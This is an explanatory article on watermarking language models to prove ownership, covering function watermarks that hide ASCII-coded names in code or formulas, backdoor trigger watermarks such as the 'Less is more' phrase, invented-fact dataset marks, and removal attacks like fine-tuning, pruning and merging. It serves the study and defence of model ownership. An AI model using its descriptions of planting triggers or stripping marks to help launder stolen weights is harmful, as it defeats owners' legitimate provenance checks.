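# Function watermarking of language models and its vulnerability to removal attacks

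## What it means to watermark a model's function

A function watermark is a secret mark that a language model's owner teaches the model as a piece of knowledge. The owner invents a small computer program or mathematical formula, encodes a message in its numbers, and trains the model until it can reproduce the program or formula on request. If somebody else's chatbot later looks like a copy, the owner asks it about the program or formula and reads the message from the reply. A removal attack is any change that the holder of a copy makes to the model or its replies to keep the owner from reading the message.

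A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It stores what it has learned in its weights, which are billions of numbers that fit in a file, so anyone who has the file has the model.

### How copies arise, and what the owner can see

Many model owners lose control of their weights by publishing them, and others by selling them to customers. Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, hosts many whose licences forbid commercial use, but Li, Chen and colleagues point out in *Turning Your Strength into Watermark* that anyone can download such a model and sell access to it anyway. Customers who buy weights can pass them on, and in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) gave this risk as their reason for watermarking models.

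Leaks are the third route. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral, later confirmed that it was an internal Mistral model leaked by an employee of an early-access customer. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), discusses this case alongside that of Llama3-V, whose developers released it in 2024 without crediting MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, the open model they had derived it from, and withdrew it after public criticism. Hosting companies are another weak point. In October 2026 intruders broke into Fireworks AI, which runs models for other firms, and reached its development machines on October 24, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. They accessed data that included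 some customers' incomplete model weights, as 林 (2026) reported in *警惕AI資安風險*.

Even lawful reuse of a model can be hard to recognise from outside. In March 2026 the coding-tool company Cursor launched Composer 2 without saying that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The origin came out only after Kimi employees examined the product, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). Moonshot's public statement described the arrangement as an authorised commercial partnership (reproduced in Willison, 2026). Cursor's co-founder conceded that leaving out the name was "a miss", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*.

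When a copy of a model runs on someone else's servers, the owner cannot compare its weights with the original's and can only send it questions and read the answers, which rules out many ways of marking a model. Researchers call checking for a watermark under these conditions black-box verification.

### Marks in text, in weights and in behaviour

The best-known watermarks for language models mark the text they write. In one common design, the software that runs the model divides the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list and makes green tokens more likely to be chosen. A detector then counts the green tokens in a passage. This helps identify machine-written text but does little for the owner of published weights, because the software around the model applies the watermark, and Li and colleagues note that an experienced attacker can find and delete that code. Text watermarking and ownership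 watermarking overlap in some schemes. Some researchers train the preference for certain tokens into the weights, which Xu and colleagues still class as text watermarking because the purpose is to trace text. A few recent schemes use a similar statistical signal as proof of ownership, but only in answers on subjects such as mathematics or medicine.

The first watermarks meant to protect the model itself were placed in its weights. Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, described their method as the first attempt to watermark a deep neural network. They averaged the filters in one layer of an image classifier into a single list of numbers *w*, then multiplied that list by a secret matrix *X* with one row for each bit of the message. A bit is 1 if its row's product with *w* is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. For example, if *w* is (0.2, −0.5,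 0.1) and the secret row is (1, −1, 0.5), the product is 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.75, so the bit is 1.

Uchida and colleagues made the bits spell a chosen message by adding a penalty to the training objective that grows whenever a product has the wrong sign. A large network has many sets of weights that perform about equally well, and the penalty steers training towards a set that also carries the message. They put 256 bits into a layer with 576 averaged weights, and the classifier's error on test images was 7.97%, against 8.04% without the mark. The method is limited because the owner needs the suspect model's weights to read the message.

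Adi and colleagues removed that limit a year later by moving the mark into the model's outputs. They used a known attack, the backdoor, in which someone trains a model to give particular wrong outputs for secret inputs. Their secret inputs were 100 abstract images, each with a randomly chosen label, such as "automobile". They trained image classifiers on ordinary photographs and included two of the abstract images in each training batch. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs in ten categories, the marked classifier gave the planted label to all 100 abstract images, while an unmarked one matched 7, about as many as guessing would. Accuracy on ordinary photographs was 93.81% with the mark and 93.42% without it. To check for the mark, the owner only needs to submit the images and look at the labels.

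Other researchers adapted the backdoor to language models, using a trigger phrase as the secret input. In the version Li and colleagues used for comparison, the owner appends "Less is more" to any request and the marked model replies "This is a watermarked output". One such pair can convey only a yes-or-no answer about ownership, and a longer message generally takes several pairs. The reply is also unrelated to the request, so an alert host could notice it, and anyone who discovers the trigger can misuse it.

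A function watermark still uses a secret question, but the model's answer makes sense. Li and colleagues ask their watermarked model to write a Python function that reverses a list. It responds with a few plausible lines of code containing a list of the numbers 84, 73, 70 and 83, which are the ASCII codes for the letters TIFS.

### The two senses of "function"

The word "function" has two meanings here. A language model is a function in the mathematical sense, a rule that assigns an output to each input, because it takes a prompt and returns a reply. The watermark is a property of this input-output behaviour at a small number of prompts that only the owner knows. Anyone who copies the weights also copies the behaviour, whatever hardware the copy runs on. The "function" that the owner makes up is much smaller, a few lines of Python or a formula such as y = 84x² + 73. It is the carrier into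 which the owner writes the message, and Li and colleagues call the result watermarked knowledge.

To remove the watermark, an attacker must change the model's behaviour on the prompts that concern the carrier while leaving it alone on nearly all others. This is difficult because the attacker has every weight and can try any prompt, but does not know which of an enormous number of possible prompts concern the carrier.

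The idea was first applied to datasets. In November 2023 Li, Chen and colleagues, most of them at the University of Science and Technology of China, presented FunctionMarker, a method for owners of training text. The owner adds passages about invented mathematical functions to the text, with a message such as "AI" written as the character codes 65 and 73. A model that someone else trains on this text learns the functions, and its answers reveal where its training data came from. The same group's *Turning Your Strength into Watermark*, whose journal version dates from 2025, watermarks the model instead of the dataset.

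A model owner controls the training that embeds the watermark, whereas a dataset owner depends on the mark taking hold in a training run that someone else designs. The model owner chooses the carrier, the accompanying text and the number of repetitions, and tests the result before release, but has to worry about what others do to the model afterwards.

Many papers would call this kind of mark a fingerprint. Researchers once used that word only for traits a model has without anyone inserting them, such as its characteristic answers to a fixed set of questions. Xu and colleagues now use "fingerprinting" for both and separate "intrinsic" methods from "invasive" ones, which alter the weights to plant a mark. In their terms, a function watermark is an invasive fingerprint.

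### The operations on a model that matter here

Knowledge injection means adding new facts or skills to a model after its main training. Developers often do this to give a general model medical knowledge or better programming skills. One method lets the model look up information in an external store while it answers, but this doesn't work for watermarking because a thief who takes only the weights leaves the store behind. Developers have to put the watermark into the weights, either by editing them directly or by fine-tuning.

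Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Each example shifts the weights slightly to make the desired answer more probable. Li and colleagues fine-tune on questions about the carrier paired with the watermarked code, mixed into a much larger set of ordinary conversations that they call the external dataset. An attacker can also fine-tune the copy on text without the mark, hoping that the model forgets the mark.

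LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is an economical form of fine-tuning and the one Li and colleagues use. It freezes each large table of weights *W* and learns a correction to it as the product of two thin tables, so that the layer computes with

W′ = W + BA.

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16,777,216 numbers. With a rank of 8, *B* has 4,096 rows and 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, so the owner trains only 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as in *W*. The product *BA* is the same size as *W* and can change every weight, but its rank is at most 8, which limits the changes it can make. After training, the owner permanently adds *BA* to *W* and releases a single set of weights, so there is no separate component to remove.

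Model merging combines the weights of models that share an architecture and usually an ancestor, often by averaging them, so a weight of 0.8 in one model and 0.6 in the other becomes 0.7. Hobbyists merge models to combine the models' skills. Li and colleagues test a variant in which the attacker trains a LoRA correction on an unwatermarked version of the model and adds it to the watermarked one.

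Pruning sets the least important weights to zero to save computation. The simplest rule drops the weights closest to zero, and better rules also consider how large each weight's inputs are. Quantisation keeps every weight but stores it with less precision. A model with seven billion weights takes about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about 7 gigabytes in the common Int8 format, which allows only 256 distinct values per number. Users prune, quantise, merge and fine-tune models for legitimate reasons, so a watermark may disappear without anyone trying to remove it.

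Perplexity is a measurement rather than an operation. It expresses how surprising a text is to a given model. For a text *T* of *n* tokens t₁, …, tₙ,

PPL(T) = exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) ),

where P is the probability that the model gives to each token after seeing the ones before it. If the model gives every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely options each time. Fluent, predictable prose scores low and gibberish scores high. An owner uses perplexity to check that marked text looks natural, and a suspicious host can use the same formula to screen incoming questions for oddities.

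### Five requirements

Uchida and colleagues gave an early list of requirements for a model watermark: fidelity, robustness, capacity (room for a long message), security against unauthorised reading, and efficiency. Li and colleagues state five requirements for language models. They use two terms differently from Xu and colleagues and from Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, so the papers are easy to misread when compared.

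| Requirement in Li and colleagues | What it demands | Term in Xu and colleagues and in Nasery and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | The owner can read the mark from a marked model and does not find it in an unmarked one | Effectiveness for marked models, reliability for unmarked ones |
| Fidelity | The marked model does its ordinary work as well as the original | Harmlessness |
| Stealth | Outsiders can hardly detect the mark or the act of checking for it | Stealthiness |
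| Robustness | The mark survives changes to the model | Robustness, which also covers changes to prompts and replies |
| Harmlessness | The mark opens no new security hole | None of their five |

Nasery and colleagues call a mark harmless if it does not reduce the model's abilities, while Li and colleagues mean that an attacker cannot use the mark to do harm.

Two rates measure a watermark's effectiveness. The extraction success rate (ESR) is the share of the owner's test questions on which the marked model's answers contain the mark, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share on which an unmarked model's answers appear to contain it. Both are needed because a checking rule that found the owner's name in any list of numbers would have a perfect ESR but be worthless as evidence, since it would also find the name in an unmarked model's answers.

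Robustness is the most disputed of the five because the result depends on the attacker. Nasery and colleagues object that most researchers test only everyday changes, such as a little more fine-tuning on a public dataset, and that few test against a host who is trying to defeat the check.

### Who holds what

A threat model describes what each side can do and what it knows. The owner of a function watermark controls the weights fully while planting the mark but has no control over them afterwards. When checking for the mark, the owner sees only the text that the suspect service returns. The attacker has the complete weights and can retrain or compress them offline. The attacker also runs the service and so chooses the sampling settings, the hidden instructions that precede each conversation and the template that wraps each question. In most of their tests, Li and colleagues also let the attacker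 know which parts of the network received the mark.

Nasery and colleagues assume that the method is public, that an attacker can rerun the whole procedure, and that only the random choices behind a particular mark are secret. Adi and colleagues made a similar assumption in 2018. This is standard practice in cryptography, and it is prudent here because the methods are published. For a function watermark, the secrets are the carrier, the questions that elicit it and the external dataset used alongside it in training. Keeping the carrier secret is especially important, because Li and colleagues found that an attacker who knows it can train the mark away.

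The attacker also faces limits. A removal counts only if the copy stays useful, since setting every weight to zero would erase any watermark along with the model. Adi and colleagues also exclude an attacker who could train an equally good model from scratch, since that attacker could always end up with an unmarked one. Nasery and colleagues add that the attacker has no other model of the same quality to write the replies, reasoning that anyone who had one would not need the stolen copy. This assumption is the most open to doubt, because a host might accept slightly worse replies to hide where the model came from.

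How much information the watermark must carry depends on how the owner distributed the weights. For a published model, Li and colleagues embed the owner's identity, and finding it in a suspect service is enough. For a model that the owner sells, they propose a second mark with the customer's identity, so that a resold copy can be traced to the buyer who leaked it. Uchida and colleagues had already suggested individual marks for this purpose in 2017. Such marks need enough capacity to encode a name, and the nine-letter word that Li and colleagues use in most of their tests takes 72 bits.

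Verifying a watermark can also help someone remove it, because a hostile party who sees a trigger can retrain the copy on it. The basic scheme of Adi and colleagues therefore relies on an honest referee, such as a judge. They also suggest planting several triggers and revealing one per dispute, but too many triggers reduce the model's accuracy.

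## Choosing the knowledge and writing the mark into it

The owner first chooses a piece of knowledge that can carry a message. In *Turning Your Strength into Watermark*, Li and colleagues require this knowledge to be correct, to bring no new risks, to contain parts that the owner can alter freely, and to be identifiable, meaning that a question can call up this piece and no other. They require correctness because they believe that fine-tuning a model on errors or biased material makes it more likely to state falsehoods.

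### Which knowledge can carry a mark

The owner can't alter most ordinary facts without making them false. Li and colleagues give "Steve Jobs is the founder of Apple" as an example of knowledge. It is correct, harmless and easy to ask about, but a different name would make it false. The owner could change the numbers in a table of drug doses, but a wrong dose could injure someone. The owner can safely change every digit in a random string, but no natural question leads to it. The owner would have to tie the string to an arbitrary trigger phrase, as in a backdoor watermark.

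A short piece of example code meets all four conditions. For instance, code that shows how to reverse a list can use any numbers in the list. Li and colleagues name comments, lists and sets as the places in code where an owner can write the mark. Comments look like the weakest choice, since a host can strip them without affecting what the code does. Examples in mathematics textbooks also leave room for a mark. "y = 84x² + 73 is a quadratic function" stays true whatever numbers the owner picks, as long as the first is not zero. Li and colleagues also used even functions such as y = cos(73x), and functions in the programming language C.

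Identifiability conflicts with secrecy. In one illustration, the owner asks for "a Reverse function", but any customer might make the same request and see the marked list. In another, the owner asks for `reverse_fun`, a name that few strangers would type. A more unusual name makes it less likely that someone will find the mark by accident.

Correctness is easy to get wrong. Several of the carriers that Li and colleagues print contain bugs:

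- The reverse function in their diagrams ends by returning `reversList.reverse()`. In Python that command reorders the list in place and returns nothing, so the function returns the empty value `None`.
- One of the ten functions in their main experiments, `join_fun`, tries to print a variable that it never defines, so it stops with an error.
- Their C function for finding the smallest number in a list keeps the larger number at each comparison. Given 84, 73, 70 and 83, it returns 84.

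These slips leave the message readable, because the owner reads the list without running the code. But they put faulty code into the training text, and a programmer who tried the function would notice that it fails. An owner can avoid this by running every carrier before training on it.

### Two marks written and read back

Both standard examples use ASCII, a public table that gives each common character a number from 0 to 127. Capital letters run from 65 to 90 and lowercase letters from 97 to 122.

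Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *FunctionMarker*, write the message "AI" into a formula. Its two codes, 65 and 73, need a formula with two free coefficients, such as y = sin(ax) + b. Setting a = 65 and b = 73 gives

y = sin(65x) + 73,

and the owner gives this formula an invented name, `sin_fun`. To read the message, the owner asks a suspect model what `sin_fun` is. If the reply contains the formula, the owner takes the multiplier of x first and the added constant second, gets 65 and 73, and looks them up to recover A and I. The order matters, since taking the constant first would give "IA". The owner should also go by each number's role in the formula, because a model might write the same function as 73 + sin(65x).

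For "TIFS", Li and colleagues first fill a Python list with four random numbers and then overwrite them one by one with the codes. A working version looks like this:

```python
def reverse_fun():
    reverse_list = [84, 73, 70, 83]
    reverse_list.reverse()
    print(reverse_list)
```

To decode the mark, the owner asks the model to write `reverse_fun`, copies the numbers between the square brackets, and converts them to the letters T, I, F and S. The owner must take the numbers from the code, not its output, because running the function prints them in reverse as 83, 70, 73 and 84, which spells "SFIT". A companion function that adds up the same list would print 310, which can't be turned back into the letters.

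ASCII disguises the message without encrypting it. Anyone who sees the list and thinks to try the ASCII table can read the name. Li and colleagues suggest Base64 as an alternative, but it is also a public code that anyone can reverse.

### How much the swap disturbs the text

Li and colleagues wanted the marked text to read as naturally as possible. They first stated this as an optimisation problem: among all texts that contain the encoded message, find the one with the lowest perplexity. Searching every possible text is impractical, so they looked instead for tokens that an owner can replace without much effect. For a text *T*, and a copy *T′* in which one token has changed, they define the modification loss as

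R(T, T′) = PPL(T′) − PPL(T).

A value near zero means both versions are about equally natural to the model, and a large positive value means the replacement looks out of place.

Consider a hypothetical function with 40 tokens and a perplexity of 10. Perplexity averages over all the tokens, so replacing a number of probability 1/50 with one of probability 1/100 multiplies the perplexity by the fortieth root of 2, about 1.017. The perplexity rises to 10.17, a loss of 0.17. Replacing a keyword of probability 1/2 with a word of probability 1/100,000 multiplies the perplexity by about 1.31, raising it to 13.1, a loss of 3.1. This doesn't count any reduction the wrong word causes in the probabilities of later tokens.

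Li and colleagues measured the average change in perplexity over many token replacements on six open models with three or seven billion weights. Replacing an element of a list changed perplexity by between −0.11 and −0.04, and replacing an element of a set changed it by between −0.17 and 0.01. Replacing other tokens in the same kinds of function raised it by 2.68 to 6.19. On Baize-7b-v2, the change was −0.04 for list elements and 4.72 for other tokens in the function. The negative values mean that the text became slightly more predictable after the swap, but by too little to matter.

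These averages are for single replacements, but an owner overwrites the whole list with a particular name. Li and colleagues also measured complete marked passages on the unmarked models and found an average perplexity of 11.74, compared with 10.12 for ordinary training text and 28.24 for backdoor passages. The marked passages therefore look a little less natural than ordinary training text, but much more natural than backdoor passages.

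### A flawed proof and a sound one

Li and colleagues also offer a proof that the swap leaves perplexity (PPL) unchanged. Their theorem concerns a list *T* of whole numbers drawn uniformly at random from 0 to *N*. They claim that if one element tᵢ is replaced by another number *X* drawn in the same way, the new list *T′* satisfies PPL(T′) = PPL(T).

The proof goes wrong at its first equation, which reads

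P(tᵢ | t₀, …, tᵢ₋₁) = P(t₀, …, tᵢ₋₁) · P(tᵢ).

The left side is the probability of the number given the text before it, but the right side is the probability that both occur, assuming they are independent. If the earlier text has a probability of 1/1,000 and the number 1/100, the right side is 1/100,000, while the left side is still 1/100.

The error does no damage to the conclusion, because the same wrong factor multiplies both tᵢ and *X* and the two sides still match. Independence gives the result directly. If the earlier text has no bearing on which number comes next, then

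P(tᵢ | t₀, …, tᵢ₋₁) = P(tᵢ) = 1/(N + 1),

and the same holds for *X*, so the swap leaves that term of the perplexity unchanged.

The claim that nothing changes also needs justification for the tokens after the number, but Li and colleagues only say that they can "estimate" this. That is reasonable for the Python functions, since the later list elements are independent of the earlier ones and the remaining code refers to the list by name. It fails when later text depends on the number. In *FunctionMarker*, the passage about y = cos 3x + 1 also states the function's period, 2π/3. Changing the 3 to 65 makes the period 2π/65, so the owner has to correct the explanation as well.

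The theorem also differs from practice in how it treats perplexity, which is calculated from the language model's probabilities. A model trained on real code does not treat list elements as random draws. After "1, 2, 3", for example, it gives 4 a high probability. The theorem therefore describes an idealised model whose probabilities match the way the owner made the list.

The other gap is that a name in ASCII is far from a uniform draw. Letters occupy only 52 of the 128 codes, and some letters are much more common than others. The list that spells "Watermark" is 87, 97, 116, 101, 114, 109, 97, 114, 107, with 97 and 114 each appearing twice. The chance that nine numbers drawn uniformly from 0 to 127 would all be letters is about one in 3,300, so a suspicious reader who found such a list would have good reason to try decoding it. Li and colleagues concede that real lists may depart from the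 uniform distribution and rely instead on the measured losses, which are better evidence than the theorem.

An owner could close the second gap by scrambling the codes first, adding a secret random number between 0 and 127 to each code and subtracting 128 from any total above 127. For example, the secret numbers 19, 102, 55 and 8 turn the codes for TIFS into 103, 47, 125 and 91, which spell no name and are uniformly distributed if the secret numbers are. The owner then has to keep the secret numbers and be able to show that they existed before the dispute.

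### How long a message fits

For formulas, Li and colleagues gave a simple rule in 2023. A function with α coefficients holds

Z = 8α bits,

because each coefficient holds one character and a character takes up one byte. The sine function above holds 16 bits, and a quadratic with three coefficients holds 24. Writing the nine letters of "Watermark" into sine functions would take five of them. The rule counts storage and overstates how hard the message is to guess. A character that must be a letter has only 52 possible values, or about 5.7 bits, so nine random letters amount to about 51 bits rather than 72.

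Li and colleagues point out that decimal coefficients, as in y = 3.14x + 2.71, can hold more of the mark. An owner could use ASCII codes to write both letters of "AI" into a single coefficient, 65.73. But a model that has learned 84.70, which encodes "TF", may well write 84.7, so the owner would need a rule for restoring lost zeros.

Lists can hold longer marks, since the owner can extend them without changing what the code does. In the 2025 paper, Li and colleagues tested marks of 9, 15, 20, 25 and 30 bytes on Open-LLaMA-3b and Baize-7b-v2, and the extraction success rate stayed close to 100% at every length. Thirty bytes is 240 bits, nearly as much as the 256 bits that Uchida and colleagues wrote directly into a classifier's weights. Appearance limits the length in practice, because a function that demonstrates sorting on thirty numbers looks stranger than one that uses nine, and Li and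 colleagues warn of this trade-off. In their main experiments, they wrote the same nine-letter word into ten different functions instead of using a longer mark.

### Names and explanations

Some carriers are easier to learn than others. In 2023 Li and colleagues fine-tuned open models on text that included fifteen invented functions, then asked the models ten questions about each function. They measured the share of answers that gave the formula correctly.

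| Invented name | Formula | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| `water_line` | ax + b | 72.3% |
| `water_fun` | ax² + bx + c | 82.3% |
| `test_fun` | ax³ + bx² + cx + d | 86.6% |
| `e_fun` | aˣ + b | 89.5% |
| `sin_fun` | sin(ax) + b | 97.1% |
| `log_fun` | log(ax) + b | 99.0% |

They blame names that already mean something, such as "water_line", and add that large coefficients give the model more to memorise. The explanation about names needs refining, because "log" also means something. The difference between the two ends of the table is that `log_fun` indicates what kind of formula to expect, while `water_line` suggests water levels and ship hulls. The number of coefficients cannot fully explain the results either, since the cubic `test_fun` has four and did better than the straight line, which has two. Because the names and formulas varied together, the experiment cannot separate their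 effects.

Adding an explanation to the formula made a larger difference. Li and colleagues compared passages that gave only the formula with passages that added a remark such as "sin_fun is a sine function". On Dolly, a collection of about 15,000 conversations, with each function appearing in 0.3% of the texts, 66.7% of answers were correct with the formula alone and 94.0% with the explanation. On a set of conversations about programming, the formula alone gave 50.6% when each function appeared in 0.4% of the texts, while adding the explanation gave 93.3% with half as many passages.

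These figures may not hold for an encoded name. Li and colleagues tested random coefficients, and the samples they print have small ones such as 1, 2 and 3. If large coefficients are harder to learn, the codes for letters, which run from 65 to 122, should be harder than the numbers they tested. But the models learned the letter codes in the Python lists of 2025 almost perfectly, so a suitable carrier and enough training seem to overcome the difficulty.

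FunctionMarker did less well in an outside test. In *Unshaken by Weak Embedding*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared it and other methods with their own dataset watermark. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, on ordinary prose in which the marked passages made up between 0.2% and 1%. FunctionMarker failed their test for proving from the model's answers alone that it had trained on the marked data. The weaker model may explain the gap, and so may the type of text, since Li and colleagues had mixed their marked questions and answers into other questions and answers. The result still shows that a carrier that works on one model and dataset may not work on another.

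### Invented facts as carriers

Instead of inventing a function, an owner can mark a dataset with false but believable facts, as in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (Cui, Wei and colleagues, 2025). The paper's main example is the Heritage Pie, a supposedly traditional dessert from Argentina that contains pheasant, okra and papaya. No such pie exists, so a model that can name its ingredients has probably trained on the marked dataset.

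To build such a fact, they start from FrameNet, a database that sorts words by the kind of situation they describe, and choose one of 19 categories at random, such as food, clothing or buildings. The language model GPT-4o-mini generates a plausible name for something in that category. They then pick attributes to describe it, such as country, protein, vegetable and fruit. GPT-4o-mini lists 50 real possibilities for each attribute, and one is picked at random from each list. A second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then writes many documents about the invented thing, with instructions to avoid repetition and vary the details.

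Four attributes with 50 options each allow 6.25 million combinations, or about 22.6 bits. Cui and colleagues choose among them at random and encode no message, but an owner could assign a name or serial number to each combination. *EditMF* (2025) describes a similar scheme, which turns an encrypted identifier into a fictional author, a novel and its protagonist, each from a set of 256 names. Each triple has 256³ possible values, so it can hold 24 bits, or three ASCII characters.

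Cui and colleagues trained models with 160 million weights from scratch on 100 million tokens of web text and other documents, including the ones they invented. A statistical test detected the fact at every document length they tried when the data included at least 256 invented documents (256 was less than 0.1% of the data). Facts with more attributes left a stronger trace. More varied wording weakened it slightly, but the difference shrank as the number of documents grew.

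They accept that weakening because variety gets the documents past filters. Developers routinely remove duplicates from training text before using it, and someone who suspects a watermark can filter more aggressively. Cui and colleagues put 25 documents about the pie, each 100 tokens long, into a sample of 10 million tokens and tried three filters:

- An exact-match filter deletes long passages that recur word for word, typically runs of 50 tokens. The longest phrase that the pie documents had in common was "The Heritage Pie is a", which occurred five times, so the filter left them alone. It removed about half of a rival watermark that repeated the same 100 tokens.
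- A fuzzy filter looks for near-copies. It scores two documents as 1 minus the number of edits needed to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer one, and treats a score above 0.8 as duplication. Two 100-token documents that need 52 edits score 0.48, which was the highest score among the pie documents.
- An adversarial filter counts how often each run of 5, 10 or 20 tokens occurs and measures how surprising a language model finds it. Random strings and repeated text stood out on these two measures. The pie documents looked like the rest of the data, so removing them would have meant throwing away much of the good text.

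These filters matter most to a dataset owner, since a model owner runs the training that embeds the mark. A function watermark would behave differently under them because its numbers must recur exactly in every passage. The formula y = sin(65x) + 73 is far too short to trigger a filter that looks for 50 matching tokens, but a comma-separated list of thirty numbers may be long enough. The fixed numbers can also help the mark survive paraphrasing. When Li and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite passages about their functions, the wording changed in the examples they print, but the formulas stayed the same.

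Invented facts do more harm to truthfulness. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that planting false information could lower the quality of the data, but they argue that the documents are hidden inside web pages, so ordinary readers never see them and only people who scrape the pages without permission are harmed. This argument doesn't help a model owner, whose own customers would use the model trained on the invented pie. The correctness condition of Li and colleagues would rule out the pie altogether.

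This objection does not apply to an invented function, because its description is a definition. Once someone defines `sin_fun` as y = sin(65x) + 73, that description is true. "Heritage Pie is from Argentina", however, is a false claim about the world. The harm is slight for a dessert, though a user who asks about Argentine cooking might be told about it. But the categories used by Cui and colleagues also include laws, medical instruments and weapons, and a model that describes a nonexistent law could do real damage. An owner who prefers invented facts can restrict them to trivial subjects and check that the invented name does not belong to anything real.

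*SEAL* (2025) uses a true fact instead. It edits the model so that the model's internal representation of a word such as "Paris" matches a secret string of bits, while the model still answers "France" when asked where Paris is. The model learns nothing false, but its reply does not change, so the owner cannot read the bits from the wording.

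## Teaching the marked knowledge to the model

Once the owner writes a mark into a carrier, the model must learn to reproduce it exactly. This is harder than learning an ordinary fact, since one wrong number corrupts a letter of the message. A model that got each of the nine numbers in "Watermark" right 99% of the time, independently of the others, would get the whole list right only 91% of the time. The owner can teach the model the mark by fine-tuning it on marked text, or by calculating a change to the weights and applying it directly.

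### Fine-tuning step by step

Li and colleagues use fine-tuning for their function watermarks and set out the procedure as an algorithm. Once the carrier's list holds the message, five steps remain:

1. Write several questions that ask for the carrier by name, such as "Write a reverse_fun function."
2. Build the marked texts. For each one, pick a question at random and give the marked code as the answer.
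3. Mix the marked texts into the external dataset of ordinary conversations.
4. Train a LoRA correction on the mixture.
5. Merge the correction into the weights and release the model.

The questions vary in wording so that the model ties the code to the function's name rather than to one phrasing, but the answer is always the same because the owner needs the same numbers back each time. Each marked text is laid out as a conversation, with an opening sentence about a human and an AI assistant and a label before each turn.

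For each token in an answer, the training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If the unmarked model gives the first number, 87, a probability of 1/100, the penalty is 4.6. Once the probability reaches 0.99, the penalty is 0.01 and there is little left to learn. Li and colleagues place the LoRA corrections in the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, and in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately.

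### How reliably the models learned the functions

Li and colleagues taught the ten Python functions that carry the word "Watermark" to six open models from 2023: Open-LLaMA with three and seven billion weights, and LLaMA, Baize-v2 and two versions of Vicuna with seven billion each. The marked texts for each function equalled 0.5% of the external dataset, or 5% for all ten. For Code-Alpaca, a programming dataset of 20,000 conversations, that was 100 marked texts per function and 1,000 in total.

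To read the mark, they asked each model for each function in 11 ways, including "Please write a … function" and "Can you give me a sample of … function?". That makes 110 questions per model, so each failure lowers the success rate by 0.9 percentage points. They set the sampling temperature to zero, so the model always chose its most probable token. They do not say whether the 11 question forms also appeared in training. If the forms did, the test shows that the models remembered familiar questions but is weaker evidence that they would answer new wordings.

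The average extraction success rate was 99.4%, and none of the unmarked models produced the mark. C functions and mathematical formulas were also tried as carriers, and both reached 100% on all three models tested.

For comparison, Li and colleagues planted a backdoor watermark with the same share of marked text, and report an average success rate of 81.2%. Their own results for the individual models average about 88%, and nearly all of the gap comes from one external dataset:

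| External dataset | Function watermark | Backdoor watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, general instructions | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| Dolly, general conversations | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Code-Alpaca, programming | 98.9% | 67.1% |

Li and colleagues attribute their method's advantage to the logic of the marked text, which they think makes it easier to learn than an unrelated reply. But the backdoor replies in Alpaca and Dolly were just as unrelated to the requests, and the models learned them almost perfectly. A mark that is itself code may be easier to learn from programming data, though the experiment is not enough to establish this.

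The backdoor results also vary widely between runs. With Dolly and 5% marked text, Vicuna v1.5 answered the trigger "Less is more" correctly 100% of the time in the main test but 38.7% in a later comparison of triggers. The choice of trigger matters too, and its effect depends on the model. "Wow!" worked 4.0% of the time on the smaller Open-LLaMA and 98.6% on LLaMA. The experiments therefore show that models can learn function watermarks very reliably, but they are weaker evidence that backdoors are harder to learn.

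### How much marked text, and how much ordinary text

An owner wants to use as little marked text as possible, because less marked text disturbs the model less. Li and colleagues varied the total watermark ratio from 1% to 5% on three models, with Code-Alpaca and Dolly as external datasets. The success rate generally rose with the ratio and was above 90% at 2%. On Code-Alpaca, 2% is 400 marked texts, or 40 for each of ten functions. These success rates agree with the group's earlier results for formulas that came with an explanation. However, a mark that a model has barely learned may not last, and Li and colleagues raised the ratio to 20% for their pruning test.

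Leaving out the external dataset had a much larger effect. With it, all six models in this experiment produced the mark 100% of the time. Without it, three models never produced the mark, LLaMA produced it 0.9% of the time, and the two Vicuna models produced it 50.0% and 46.3% of the time. Li and colleagues suggest that the marked texts alone are too few and too uniform to provide useful training signals, so the model never learns the carrier.

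This explanation is doubtful, because small, repetitive training sets do not always fail. In *FPEdit*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models on ten trigger-answer pairs and 50 ordinary samples. After three passes through these 60 texts, the models gave the right answer 72.8% of the time. Another method, which repeats each of ten pairs 32 times and adds no ordinary text, reached 89.5%. The comparison with function watermarking is imperfect, because both procedures damaged the models' general abilities and the answers were much shorter than a Python function.

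A simpler possibility is that training was too short. Removing 20,000 ordinary conversations and keeping 1,000 marked ones cuts the weight updates in each pass to about a twentieth. Li and colleagues report neither the number of passes nor the rank of the LoRA correction, so it is unclear whether they compensated for this. Training on the marked texts alone for as many updates as the full mixture received would show whether short training was the cause.

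The external dataset may also teach a model to answer in the test's format. That would fit the Vicuna results, because Vicuna's developers had already tuned it for conversation. But Baize is also a conversation model, and it scored zero.

Another reason Li and colleagues give for including ordinary text is to prevent the model from overfitting to the marked texts. This is sensible, since a model trained almost entirely on marked functions may start to produce them in reply to unrelated requests. But overfitting does not explain the failures, because an overfitted model would readily repeat the marked texts.

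### Writing an association straight into the weights

Fine-tuning adjusts many weights gradually, and the owner does not choose which weights store the new knowledge. Model editing changes a few chosen weight tables so that a particular input leads to a particular output. Researchers developed it to correct outdated facts without retraining a model.

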